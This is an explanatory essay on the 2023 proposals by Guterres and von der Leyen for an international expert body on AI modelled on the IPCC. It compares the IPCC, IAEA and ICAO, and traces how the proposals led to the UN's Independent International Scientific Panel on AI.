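# The 2023 calls by Guterres, von der Leyen and Sunak for an expert body on AI modelled on the climate panel

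## What the IPCC does and why leaders cited it for AI in 2023

In the second half of 2023, three political leaders called for an international expert body on artificial intelligence (AI) and cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. The IPCC is the UN body through which governments commission and approve reviews of climate science. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made his call in July, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in September, and Rishi Sunak, then British Prime Minister, in late October, days before he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The three leaders had different bodies in mind, and their proposals departed from the IPCC model to varying degrees.

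The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed this on 6 December that year. Its members are states, and *What is the IPCC?* (IPCC, 2024), a factsheet, puts their number at 195. Their representatives meet in plenary sessions, take the major decisions and elect a Bureau, which guides the scientific work. Hundreds of researchers write the reports as volunteers, without becoming members of the Panel by doing so. They write scientific assessments, which are structured expert reviews of existing research for policymakers, with a judgement of how firmly the evidence supports each finding. They do not carry out new studies for the Panel.

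The IPCC is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Under the *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, as amended by the IPCC (2013), its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy". A report may describe the warming that would follow from different levels of emissions, or the likely effects of a particular response, but it may not recommend which option a government should choose. The 1988 mandate was looser. According to the IPCC's own history, the General Assembly asked it to review the science, make recommendations and suggest elements for a possible future climate convention.

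### How an IPCC report comes about

Governments are involved in an IPCC report from the outline stage, before anyone chooses its authors. Under the rules appended to the IPCC's principles (IPCC, 2013), governments, Bureau members and observer organisations (outside bodies with a right to attend the sessions) nominate experts for a scoping meeting. The Bureau picks the participants, who draft an outline. The Panel, made up of governments, then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

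The Bureau of the working group responsible for the report selects the authors after a second round of nominations. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau itself nominate candidates, but the Bureau may also choose people who were not nominated and whom it knows from their publications. Under the rules, it should aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, a mixture of new and experienced participants, and at least one author, normally two or more, from developing countries. Governments can therefore nominate scientists but cannot appoint them, although they do elect the Bureau.

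IPCC authors work mainly from peer-reviewed literature. They may also use reports from governments and industry, but must check the quality of those sources. Under IPCC rules, they must describe any minority view that has significant scientific support, along with the arguments for it. They also use a fixed set of terms to state their confidence in their findings, so that readers can tell well-established results from tentative ones.

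Two rounds of review follow. Self-nominated experts from around the world comment on the first draft, normally over eight weeks. The authors revise it, and the second draft goes to experts and governments together, along with a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials will read. Each government sends back one integrated set of comments. Every chapter has at least two Review Editors, who make sure the authors deal with all the comments. According to the IPCC's factsheet on the review process (2024), authors also answer every comment on both drafts in writing, for later publication. Outsiders can therefore look up what a government asked for at this stage and how the authors responded.

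The last stage is the most unusual one. Governments endorse the finished text, and they do so at three levels of scrutiny, which the IPCC (2024) explains in *How does the IPCC approve reports?*:

- *Approval* applies to the Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates go through it line by line until they agree, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it.
- *Adoption* applies to the longer part of a Synthesis Report, the volume that draws a whole cycle of reports together. Delegates take it section by section, roughly a page at a time.
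- *Acceptance* applies to the full chapters. Delegates do not discuss the wording, and by accepting the text they certify that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view.

The rules allow five to seven working days for delegates to go through a Synthesis Report, which has a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of 30 to 50. The authors attend to ensure that any changes to the summary are consistent with the underlying chapters. Once governments have approved a summary, the authors may also change the chapters where needed to make them consistent with it, provided they list the changes in writing.

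The Panel must use its best endeavours to reach consensus at every stage. If it cannot agree on a report, its principles allow governments to explain their differing views and, on request, have them recorded. The rules therefore do not let one objector stop a report, but in practice delegates keep looking for wording that everyone can accept.

### What government approval brings, and what it costs

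A government that has approved a summary line by line cannot easily dismiss it afterwards as the opinion of some scientists. This is the model's main attraction for anyone who wants states to act on expert advice. The IPCC says its first report, in 1990, played a decisive role in the creation of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and that its fifth provided the scientific input to the 2015 Paris Agreement. It shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize with Al Gore. The IPCC's account of its own influence deserves some caution, and the treaties had other causes, but Reuters also found, in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), that IPCC assessments had informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades. Reuters attributed their influence on governments to the combination of expert authorship and approval by every member state.

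Governments can also use the approval session to keep statements out of the summary. When delegates met in March 2023 to approve the summary of the latest Synthesis Report, Finland tried to have it name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. This example shows an omission, not that delegates added a false statement, and the underlying chapters were not open to the same line-by-line bargaining. Still, an omission matters most in the summary. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on these sessions, describes the summaries as the IPCC's most widely circulated products, with sentences that ministers and the press reuse.

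IPCC assessments also take a long time. The IPCC dates its last completed cycle from October 2015 to July 2023, close to eight years. In that time it issued three special reports on narrower subjects and a refinement of its guidelines for counting emissions, then the three main volumes between August 2021 and April 2022, and the Synthesis Report in March 2023. Much of that time goes into necessary work, such as assessing thousands of papers and answering thousands of reviewers.

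Since then, the need for governments to agree has held up the timetable itself. The scientists who chair the working groups proposed to finish the three main volumes of the seventh cycle by September 2028, ahead of UN climate talks that November. India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China pressed for later dates, arguing that a quick process shuts out researchers from countries with fewer resources. Some of those who favour the earlier date suspect the oil producers in this group of stalling. Robert Vautard, one of the chairs, told Reuters that governments typically settle such timelines in "a matter of minutes". This one remained unsettled after nearly three years of debate. A session in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without a deal on the budget and the dates. When governments resumed it online in December, they agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable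 again, as Carbon Brief reported in *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The United States, the largest funder, had announced its withdrawal in January.

The leaders who held up the IPCC as a model in 2023 did not know any of this. They spoke within months of its completing a full cycle, and Reuters calls the present deadlock unprecedented. But the IPCC's rules already gave governments the power they later used to block the timetable, and an AI body that copied those rules would give its members the same power.

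### How AI became a matter for heads of government

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with a web browser could use. It could draft letters, explain mathematics and write computer code, and it gave politicians and voters direct experience of a technology they had mostly known from news reports. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many people who worked in the field signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) discussed that letter alongside a second, much shorter text that appeared two months later.

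The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, wrote the second text and published it on 30 May 2023. It stated in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, also signed. Yann LeCun, who shared that award with them and led AI research at Meta, did not, as IT Brew noted in *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023).

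The statement was kept to one sentence because, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. Its brevity also let people sign who disagreed about how likely extinction was, how it might happen and how to prevent it, since the sentence addressed none of these. It is therefore weak evidence about the size of the danger, and shows only that several hundred informed people took the possibility seriously. Some observers asked whether the companies were advertising the power of their own products. The statement was still hard for a head of government to ignore, because the people building the technology had themselves put its risks in the same class as nuclear war.

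The sentence did not mention climate change, and its two comparisons might have led a politician to other precedents, such as nuclear inspectors or the health agencies that watch for epidemics. The IPCC instead suits cases where governments do not know what to believe. LeCun disagreed with Hinton and Bengio, and a minister with no training in the subject had no means of deciding between them. One answer is a scientific assessment, which collects the evidence, lays out the competing views and grades the confidence that each finding deserves, but leaves open what to do. An assessment may also appeal to governments because they can commission one even when they agree on little else.

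Canada and France had already tried something similar. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for an international study group that would serve as a global point of reference for research on AI. The group was soon given a name close to the climate panel's, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Its proposed structure differed more, since the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) put companies and civil society on the steering committee beside states and scientists. The proposal led to the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 founding members launched in June 2020 with a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its working groups took on practical projects on subjects such as the future of work (French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, *Launch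 of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*), whereas the IPCC writes assessments for governments to approve.

### Five choices in the design of such a body

The Canadian and French plan shows how much room the comparison leaves. Someone who asks for "an IPCC for AI" has still to make at least five choices, and two people who use the phrase may make all of them differently:

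1. Who sits on the body?
2. Who chooses them?
3. What does it cover?
4. What does it produce?
5. Who must approve the result?

The IPCC's structure is easy to confuse because its members are states, but scientists write its reports. A proposal for a panel of scientists therefore copies the IPCC's writing teams but leaves out the Panel itself, which is made up of states. The IPCC also separates nominating experts from selecting them, so a proposal that mentions only one of these steps leaves open who makes the final choice.

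One IPCC working group assesses the physical science of climate change, another its effects and how people can adapt to them, and a third the ways of limiting it. An equally broad body on AI would study jobs, discrimination and the technology's benefits as well as its dangers, whereas a narrow one might study only the most advanced models and the worst harm they could do. The choice affects who will take part, since a government with no leading AI company may care more about access to the technology than about human extinction.

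The IPCC reviews literature that others have written, and its rules allow unpublished material only with a full justification. Its assessments take years. When Guterres spoke in July 2023, ChatGPT had been available for less than eight months. An assessment begun that month on the timetable of the IPCC's sixth cycle would have come out around the end of the decade. A body on AI would need to produce shorter or more frequent reports, and it would have to decide whether to rely on what researchers and companies choose to publish.

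An IPCC summary has standing because 195 governments agree to it line by line, but no one has found a way to speed up that step. A panel of experts who publish in their own names could report within months, though governments would be free to ignore it, as they are with any other expert report.

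## Guterres's proposal for a United Nations body on AI

Before António Guterres named the climate panel as a model, he had spoken in favour of following the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. At his press conference in New York on 12 June 2023 about disinformation on digital platforms, a reporter asked whether the UN should bring governments together over AI. According to *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, Guterres answered that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA. Pressed for details, he praised the IAEA as a solid institution built on knowledge, with some regulatory functions, even if limited ones. He did not mention the IPCC. He added that only member states could create such an agency, not the UN Secretariat, which he heads.

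The idea came from some AI executives, according to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023), and OpenAI thought such a body could restrict the deployment of AI systems, vet compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. Guterres endorsed none of these details. He said that developers were now the first to ask for regulation, but that it was unclear exactly what some of them meant by it. He also doubted that fixed rules could work, because the field moves so fast that norms agreed today would probably be out of date tomorrow. He preferred codes of conduct and other non-binding norms that governments, companies and scientists would keep revising, with binding law for a few red lines such as a ban on autonomous weapons. This preference is hard to reconcile with his praise for the IAEA, whose inspectors need fixed, binding rules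 to check against.

Five weeks later, on 18 July, the Security Council held its first debate on AI, which Britain had convened. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls "from some Member States" for a new UN entity to help govern the technology. He gave three examples of possible models, the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and, last, the IPCC. He did not say which states had made the calls. He may have deliberately attributed the idea to governments, since he had told reporters in June that only they could act on it.

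The entity Guterres described would have done much more than the IPCC does. He wanted it to help countries benefit from AI, to reduce existing and potential risks, and to "establish and administer" agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance. It would also lend expertise to governments that lacked it, and could support joint research on AI tools for development. He made only one of the five choices in designing an expert body, which was that its coverage should be very broad. He wanted companies, civil society and independent scientists involved in governing AI, but he did not say who would sit on the new entity, who would choose them or whether governments would have to approve its findings. As a first step he promised an advisory board, which would report on the options by the end of the year.

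### Inspecting, setting standards and assessing

The IAEA is best known for its inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency verify this. Each state declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors visit, measure the material, fit seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the declaration. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the matter to the Security Council, because the agency cannot force a state to comply. The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer.

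Governments founded ICAO through the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its council of member states adopts common standards on matters such as pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. National authorities write these into their own law and enforce them on airlines and manufacturers. A state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO. The agency audits how well states supervise aviation, but it does not license pilots or ground aircraft itself. Much of the pressure to comply comes from other states, which need not recognise certificates issued under weaker rules.

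Unlike the IAEA and ICAO, the IPCC only assesses research. Creating it also required only a decision by two existing organisations, whereas the IAEA and ICAO each rest on a treaty that states had to negotiate and ratify.

### Whether one body could do all three

In the same speech, Guterres gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already widely available to the public. Unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, AI tools could move around the world and leave very little trace. The private sector led the field to a degree with few parallels among strategic technologies. He did not apply these points to the agencies he went on to name, but they are stronger objections to copying some of those agencies than others.

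Inspection is the hardest function to apply to AI. IAEA inspectors can account for enriched uranium and plutonium because these are scarce, radioactive and hard to make. A trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy while leaving the original in place, so an inspector who found it where its owner had declared it would learn nothing about other copies. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2 on the day of the Security Council debate. Once a model has been published, no inspector can establish who holds it.

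Inspectors could still watch the hardware. Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which is why OpenAI's idea of tracking computing power is more practical than tracking the models themselves. Most of this hardware is also in very few countries. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first assessment by the expert panel that eventually came out of this initiative. Inspectors would therefore have few places to visit, but they would need the consent of two rival powers. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, because the leading powers of the day exempted themselves from the inspections that other states had to accept. Hardware inspections would also do little about models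 already in circulation, since they would cover the training of new ones.

ICAO's method is better suited to a private industry, because the agency's standards reach airlines and aircraft makers, which are often private too, through national regulators. One difficulty in applying it to AI is that authorities can turn away an aircraft at its destination but have no such checkpoint for a model that someone runs on their own computer. A company that sells access to its models in a country does, however, have to deal with that country's regulators. The other difficulty, which Guterres raised in June, is that AI models change too quickly for detailed standards to keep up, unlike aircraft designs.

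Outside researchers can test any model they can download, which makes an assessor's job easier. But companies know things about their newest models that nobody else does, and they decide how much to release. A panel with no right to demand data has to rely on what they publish. An inspectorate could ask for more, which is the best argument for combining assessment and inspection in one body.

There are also good reasons to keep these functions apart. An assessor that also wrote binding standards would lose the IPCC's neutrality on policy, and delegates would fight over every scientific finding because they would see it as the start of an obligation. Companies might also show inspectors confidential information that they would never show to scientists who planned to publish. A combined body is still possible. The IAEA issues safety standards and supports research alongside its inspections,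 which is probably part of what Guterres meant when he called the agency knowledge-based. A combined body for AI would need separate staff and rules for each function, and its inspections would cover only large training projects. Governments could start on the assessments immediately, but they would have to negotiate commitments with each other before introducing meaningful inspections or binding standards.

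### The risks he stressed

Guterres's account of the dangers changed with his audience. At the June press conference he said that he took seriously the developers' warning of a threat on a par with nuclear war, but that it must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing. His central question was whether people would still have a say in what AI systems do. Before the Security Council he concentrated on violence and instability, and by the autumn he was saying more about the distribution of power and wealth.

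| Risk | 18 July, Security Council | 26 October, New York | 2 November, Bletchley Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Death and destruction at the hands of terrorists, criminals or states | Damage to trust in institutions, social cohesion and democracy | Use by criminals or terrorists of models released with little thought for safety |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure and on the UN's own operations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned by name |
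| Disinformation | Hate speech, deepfakes and polarisation | A serious concern, along with fraud | A threat to democracy and human rights |
| Nuclear weapons and biotechnology | AI's interaction with both "deeply alarming" | Not mentioned | Malicious combination with biotechnology; new AI-enabled weapons |
| Surveillance | New levels of authoritarian surveillance | Surveillance and invasion of privacy | A threat to democracy and human rights |
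| Jobs | A passing reference to the world of work | Not mentioned | Disruption to job markets and economies |
| Concentration | The private sector's leading role | Expertise in a handful of companies and countries | Geopolitical tension; most advanced chips come from one sensitive place |
| Inequality | A wish for AI that bridges divides | Digital divides could become "chasms" | "This is not a risk; it's a reality" |
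| Loss of control | Malfunctions, and the developers' own warnings of existential risk | "Doomsday scenarios" set aside | People could lose control of the technology |

In *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, Guterres (2023) predicted that AI would widen inequality without immediate action. He cited a recent report in which no African country was among the top 50 for AI preparedness, and 21 of the 25 countries with the lowest scores were African. These figures show that countries were starting from very different positions, but not that AI had already widened the gap.

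Later evidence supports him on unequal access. The United Nations report found in 2026 that adoption in the global South lagged far behind the North, and that developers train and optimise their models for only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages. In an example from Tigrinya, which several million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, a machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

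Most UN members have no leading AI company, so a body that studied only the most advanced models would offer them little. Guterres's broad list therefore suited his choice of the UN as the forum. Its breadth also made the task enormous, because job losses, deepfakes and engineered viruses require different experts and kinds of evidence.

### The advisory body and the case for universal membership

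Guterres launched the promised board on 26 October as the High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the UN Advisory Body). Its members came from government, business, the technology community, civil society and academia, and served in a personal capacity. According to the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he gave them about two months to make preliminary recommendations on the international governance of AI, a shared understanding of its risks, and ways of using it to speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The members would also look for ways to link existing governance initiatives.

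Guterres did not mention the IAEA, ICAO or the IPCC at the launch. A week later, at Bletchley Park, he said the Advisory Body's first task was to examine models of technology governance that had worked and identify forms that could work for AI. He thus left the choice between inspection, standard-setting and assessment to the Advisory Body.

He was firmer about who should take part, and gave several reasons for universal membership. Different organisations had by then produced more than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI. These had much in common, but Guterres saw a real risk of incoherence and gaps without global oversight. A gap in one country's rules can become a problem for its neighbours because, as he said in July, AI tools can cross borders unnoticed. He also argued that no country or group of countries could dominate a universal body. And he wanted every country to have access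 to AI and to the data and infrastructure it requires, which a body limited to countries that produce AI would have less reason to offer.

This argument conflates two meanings of "universal". Guterres called the Advisory Body truly universal because its members came from all parts of the world. The UN's own standard is stricter, giving each state a seat and a vote, and a committee of experts small enough to do any drafting could hardly meet it. Equal votes would not produce equal influence either, because the countries and companies with the most advanced models also have most of the information about them. A universal body has to persuade them to share it.

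Another objection is that a few countries with strong AI industries could probably agree on a body, and on what it should say, much sooner than the whole UN membership could. The IPCC's long dispute over its present timetable shows how a few governments can hold up the rest. Guterres himself told his Advisory Body in October that it was working against the clock. The best reply to this objection is that delay comes less from the number of countries represented than from the need for their governments to agree. A panel of experts from every region can avoid that need, and the UN eventually tried roughly this.

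### From the Advisory Body to the UN Scientific Panel

Guterres later recalled in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* that the UN Advisory Body had recommended a scientific panel. Member states agreed to create it in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The UN General Assembly set out the panel's mandate in its resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*.

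The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report that does not prescribe policy. The UN General Assembly limited their work to non-military matters, which excludes the autonomous weapons that Guterres had told the Security Council should be banned.

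The Secretary-General recommends 40 names after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them, with at most two from any country. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. Governments appoint the experts but do not approve the text, which is the reverse of the IPCC's arrangement.

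The Panel first met, online, in March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as co-chairs. On 1 July it published a preliminary report, which members presented to governments in Geneva the following week. The report covers subjects from farming and child safety to cybersecurity. The experts warned of a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. They could not yet draw confident conclusions about the effect on jobs, or about how far AI helps non-state groups to misuse biology and chemistry. The United Nations notes in the report that members declared broad agreement with it without endorsing every point. The next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

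At least three members also worked on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which was commissioned at Bletchley as the State of the Science report. Bengio chairs it, and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany are senior advisers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Bengio and colleagues narrowed that edition to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN Panel's work.

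### What universal membership cost

Almost three years passed between Guterres's speech to the Security Council and the preliminary report, mostly because setting up a body through the UN's full membership was slow. Governments took 11 months to get from agreeing on a panel to agreeing its terms, and finding and appointing members took nearly six more. The experts then produced the report in about three months. The first full edition of the report commissioned at Bletchley came out in January 2025, about a year and a half before the Panel's preliminary report.

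Membership explains only part of the difference. Britain supported the Bletchley report with its own staff, while the UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel from existing resources and encouraged voluntary donations. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund donated, and the United Nations acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without these donations. The Panel also saved time by leaving wider consultation with outside experts until after publication. The IPCC's outside reviews come before publication, so the Panel's three months do not show how long a full assessment would take.

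The Panel's broad membership did not win over the United States either. Guterres had argued that nobody could dominate a universal body, but the Inquirer reported that an American official, Lovelace, said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent. Her first objection would carry more weight against an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA, since the Panel has no authority over anyone's AI. Her second has some basis, because although the criteria and the call for candidates were public, UN bodies carried out the review and the Secretary-General drew up the list.

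American opposition matters because many of the leading AI companies, and much of the evidence, are in the United States. The American scientists Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer nevertheless have seats on the Panel. The UN General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at the session that opens in September 2027.

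## Von der Leyen's proposal for a panel of scientists, companies and experts

Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, called for a body like the IPCC for AI twice in four days in September 2023, first before G20 leaders in New Delhi and then before the European Parliament in Strasbourg. The Parliament and the member states were in the last months of negotiating the AI Act, which the Commission had drafted. She therefore had less need than Guterres of an international body that could regulate, and she asked for one that would provide knowledge about AI.

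### The two September statements

In *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, delivered in New Delhi on 10 September, von der Leyen (2023) proposed that Europe and its partners develop a global framework for AI risks. The framework was meant to protect against "systemic societal risks" and encourage investment in safe AI, and it would eventually have to reach the wider UN membership. She then said that a body similar to the IPCC would be needed, with additional outreach to scientists, entrepreneurs and innovators, who would provide knowledge about AI's risks and potential benefits.

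She returned to the idea three days later in her annual address to the Parliament, the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023). She praised the IPCC as a global panel that gives policymakers the latest science. She wanted a similar body for AI, again covering both risks and benefits, "with scientists, tech companies and independent experts all around the table". It would allow a fast, globally coordinated response, building on the Hiroshima Process, the talks on AI governance that the G7 had begun in May.

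The two statements differ on the role of business. In New Delhi she spoke of outreach to entrepreneurs, which could mean anything from consulting them to making them members, whereas in Strasbourg she named companies as participants. She also mentioned the UN only in New Delhi and the Hiroshima Process only in Strasbourg. Her audiences may explain this difference in forum, since the G20, which met in New Delhi, includes China, India and Brazil, which are not G7 members. A few sentences in a speech are limited evidence of her intentions, but a panel that grew out of the G7 would have had different backers from one that grew out of the UN.

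In Strasbourg she also gave the panel a place in a larger plan with three pillars:

- *Guardrails* meant binding law, above all the AI Act, which she wanted the Parliament and the member states to adopt as soon as possible.
- *Governance* meant a single system of AI governance within Europe and, at the global level, the panel.
- *Guiding innovation* meant opening Europe's public supercomputers to AI start-ups and persuading companies to follow the principles of the AI Act voluntarily before it came into force. She hoped that such commitments, together with those that seven companies had made in the United States, would lead to minimum global standards.

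The panel would thus have informed rule-makers without writing rules itself. Some journalists understood her differently. Bloomberg News called her idea an oversight body in *G-20 Broadens Debate on AI Risks and Mulls Global Oversight* (2023), and Research Professional News in effect did the same in *Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wants IPCC-like body to oversee artificial intelligence*. After the Strasbourg address, Science|Business (2023) reported that the panel would be tasked with setting minimum global standards, but those standards belonged to her plans for guiding innovation. She did not ask for the panel to have any power over companies or governments.

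### What she decided and what she left open

Her answers to the five design choices were brief, and on two of them she gave none.

| Choice | New Delhi, 10 September | Strasbourg, 13 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the body? | Unclear; outreach to scientists, entrepreneurs and innovators | Scientists, technology companies and independent experts |
| Who chooses them? | Left open | Left open |
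| What does it cover? | Risks and potential benefits | Risks, benefits and the impact on societies |
| What does it produce? | Knowledge, in no stated form | By analogy with the IPCC, the latest science for policymakers |
| Who must approve the result? | Left open | Left open |

Von der Leyen's list does not include governments, which are the IPCC's only members. Read literally, her proposal kept the climate panel's purpose but not its structure, though she may have taken governments' involvement for granted. She also did not explain whom the "independent experts" would be independent of, or why she listed them separately from the scientists.

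Without an appointing authority, it is also unclear in what capacity company members would have served. If companies chose their own delegates, they would speak for their employers. If an outside authority picked individual engineers for their knowledge, the process would be closer to how the IPCC's Bureau picks authors.

Von der Leyen wanted a fast response, but she did not say whether the panel would need the government approval that slows the IPCC. She also did not specify a procedure, budget or starting date.

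### The risks she stressed

In Strasbourg, von der Leyen began with the gains she expected from AI in healthcare, productivity and the response to climate change. She then read out the extinction statement of May 2023. She said that AI had both civilian and military uses and was advancing faster than even its developers had anticipated, so the time to guide it responsibly was running short.

In describing the panel, von der Leyen spoke of a global approach to understanding "the impact of AI in our societies", a phrase that reappeared in the Bletchley Declaration seven weeks later. The phrase could cover almost any topic, and she did not list topics for the panel or make extinction its subject. She mentioned AI's effects on work elsewhere in the address, but as a matter for a summit of employers and trade unions planned for 2024.

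The quotation probably made a stronger impression than the breadth of the panel's subject. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union address* (2023), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed a trade association for the digital industry, welcomed most of the address. She supported aligning AI governance internationally but complained that the portrayal of AI was pessimistic.

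A panel confined to risks could lose the support of governments that worry more about missing out on AI, which was a practical reason to include the benefits. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) count China, France and many low-income countries among these governments in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. But they also warn that a wider subject slows the work and gives governments more to disagree about. Von der Leyen did not say how a broad panel could also provide the fast response she wanted.

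### Whether companies should have seats

A company with a seat on such a panel would be helping to judge its own products, and would have a commercial reason to play down any danger that might lead to regulation. Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard raised a related worry in August 2023, in Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?*, saying that the industry should look outside itself for meaningful regulation. Several leading companies had just made voluntary commitments at the White House, and some of them had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. She was speaking about companies as regulators, before von der Leyen proposed the panel. A panel that only assesses evidence has less power to misuse than a regulator does, but governments would rely on its findings when they wrote their rules, so a bias in the assessment could still affect the law.

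The reply is that companies hold much of the evidence. Climate scientists can measure the temperature of the sea without asking an oil company, but researchers need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased AI model. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made this point in October 2023. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman (2023) argued that businesses' transparency is essential because they do much of the most advanced work.

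Suleyman and Schmidt, however, wanted computer scientists and researchers to staff and lead the panel, and companies to report to it. They did not ask for company seats. A week later, they and five others, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, published a list of design principles, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). The panel it described would pool knowledge from companies, universities, governments and civil society, but keep its analysis free of commercial bias. It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt able to share detailed information, and it would have no regulatory authority. The executives among the signatories had an interest in this last condition, because whatever their companies disclosed would go to a body with no power over them.

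Companies hold the evidence, but that is a better reason to give a panel access to their information than to give them seats. An employee who joins a panel still has a duty of confidentiality to the employer, and the company still decides what to release. Pouget and colleagues expect conflicts of interest, legal concerns and competition to influence what companies share, and giving them seats would remove none of these problems. Company engineers know which questions to ask and can spot mistakes that outsiders would miss, but a panel could get most of that help by calling them as witnesses or asking them to review drafts. A legal right to demand documents would be more useful than either, but von der Leyen did not propose one for her panel.

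### The four pillars at Bletchley Park

Von der Leyen spoke differently about the idea at the AI Safety Summit on 2 November 2023. According to the prepared text, *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit* (von der Leyen, 2023), she recalled that she had earlier thought about "something like the IPCC for climate". She said the debate since then, for example in the Hiroshima Process, had been so intense that what was needed was even clearer. She then proposed a framework of four pillars to understand and mitigate the risks of very complex AI systems. The framework did not include the panel, though she did not say that she had given it up.

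She first called for a thriving, independent scientific community with the means to evaluate AI. It would need public funding and access to the best supercomputers. She noted that the EU already let start-ups and testers use two of its supercomputers, Lumi in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. Unlike the IPCC's authors, these scientists would run their own tests. She also no longer spoke of including companies alongside them. However, computing power alone would not have let the scientists examine models that companies keep on their own servers.

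Von der Leyen argued for scientific independence by pointing out that quantum physics had led to nuclear energy and also to the atomic bomb. She concluded that scientists must be free to call out risks. The history supports her only in part. The physicists who built the bomb worked in secret for the American government, and those who argued in 1945 against using it on Japanese cities without warning did not change the decision. Scientists also need someone in government who has to respond when they call out a risk.

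She also wanted internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing AI safety. If two laboratories test the same model in different ways, one may find a dangerous ability that the other misses, and a minister cannot tell which result to trust. Common procedures would make results comparable, so companies would not need to repeat every test for each country. Governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

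Under her third pillar, developers and others would report every significant incident caused by errors or misuse, and someone would follow it up. Her model was aviation, where she said airlines and authorities make errors public, investigate them and act on the recommendations. People in the industry regard flagging a mistake as responsible. Her account was too tidy, since accident investigators can usually recommend changes but not order them. A plane crash is also hard to hide, whereas a company may be the only one to know that its model has behaved dangerously, and it may prefer to keep quiet. A reporting system for AI therefore needs a clear definition of a significant incident, which she did not give, and some penalty for failing to report one.

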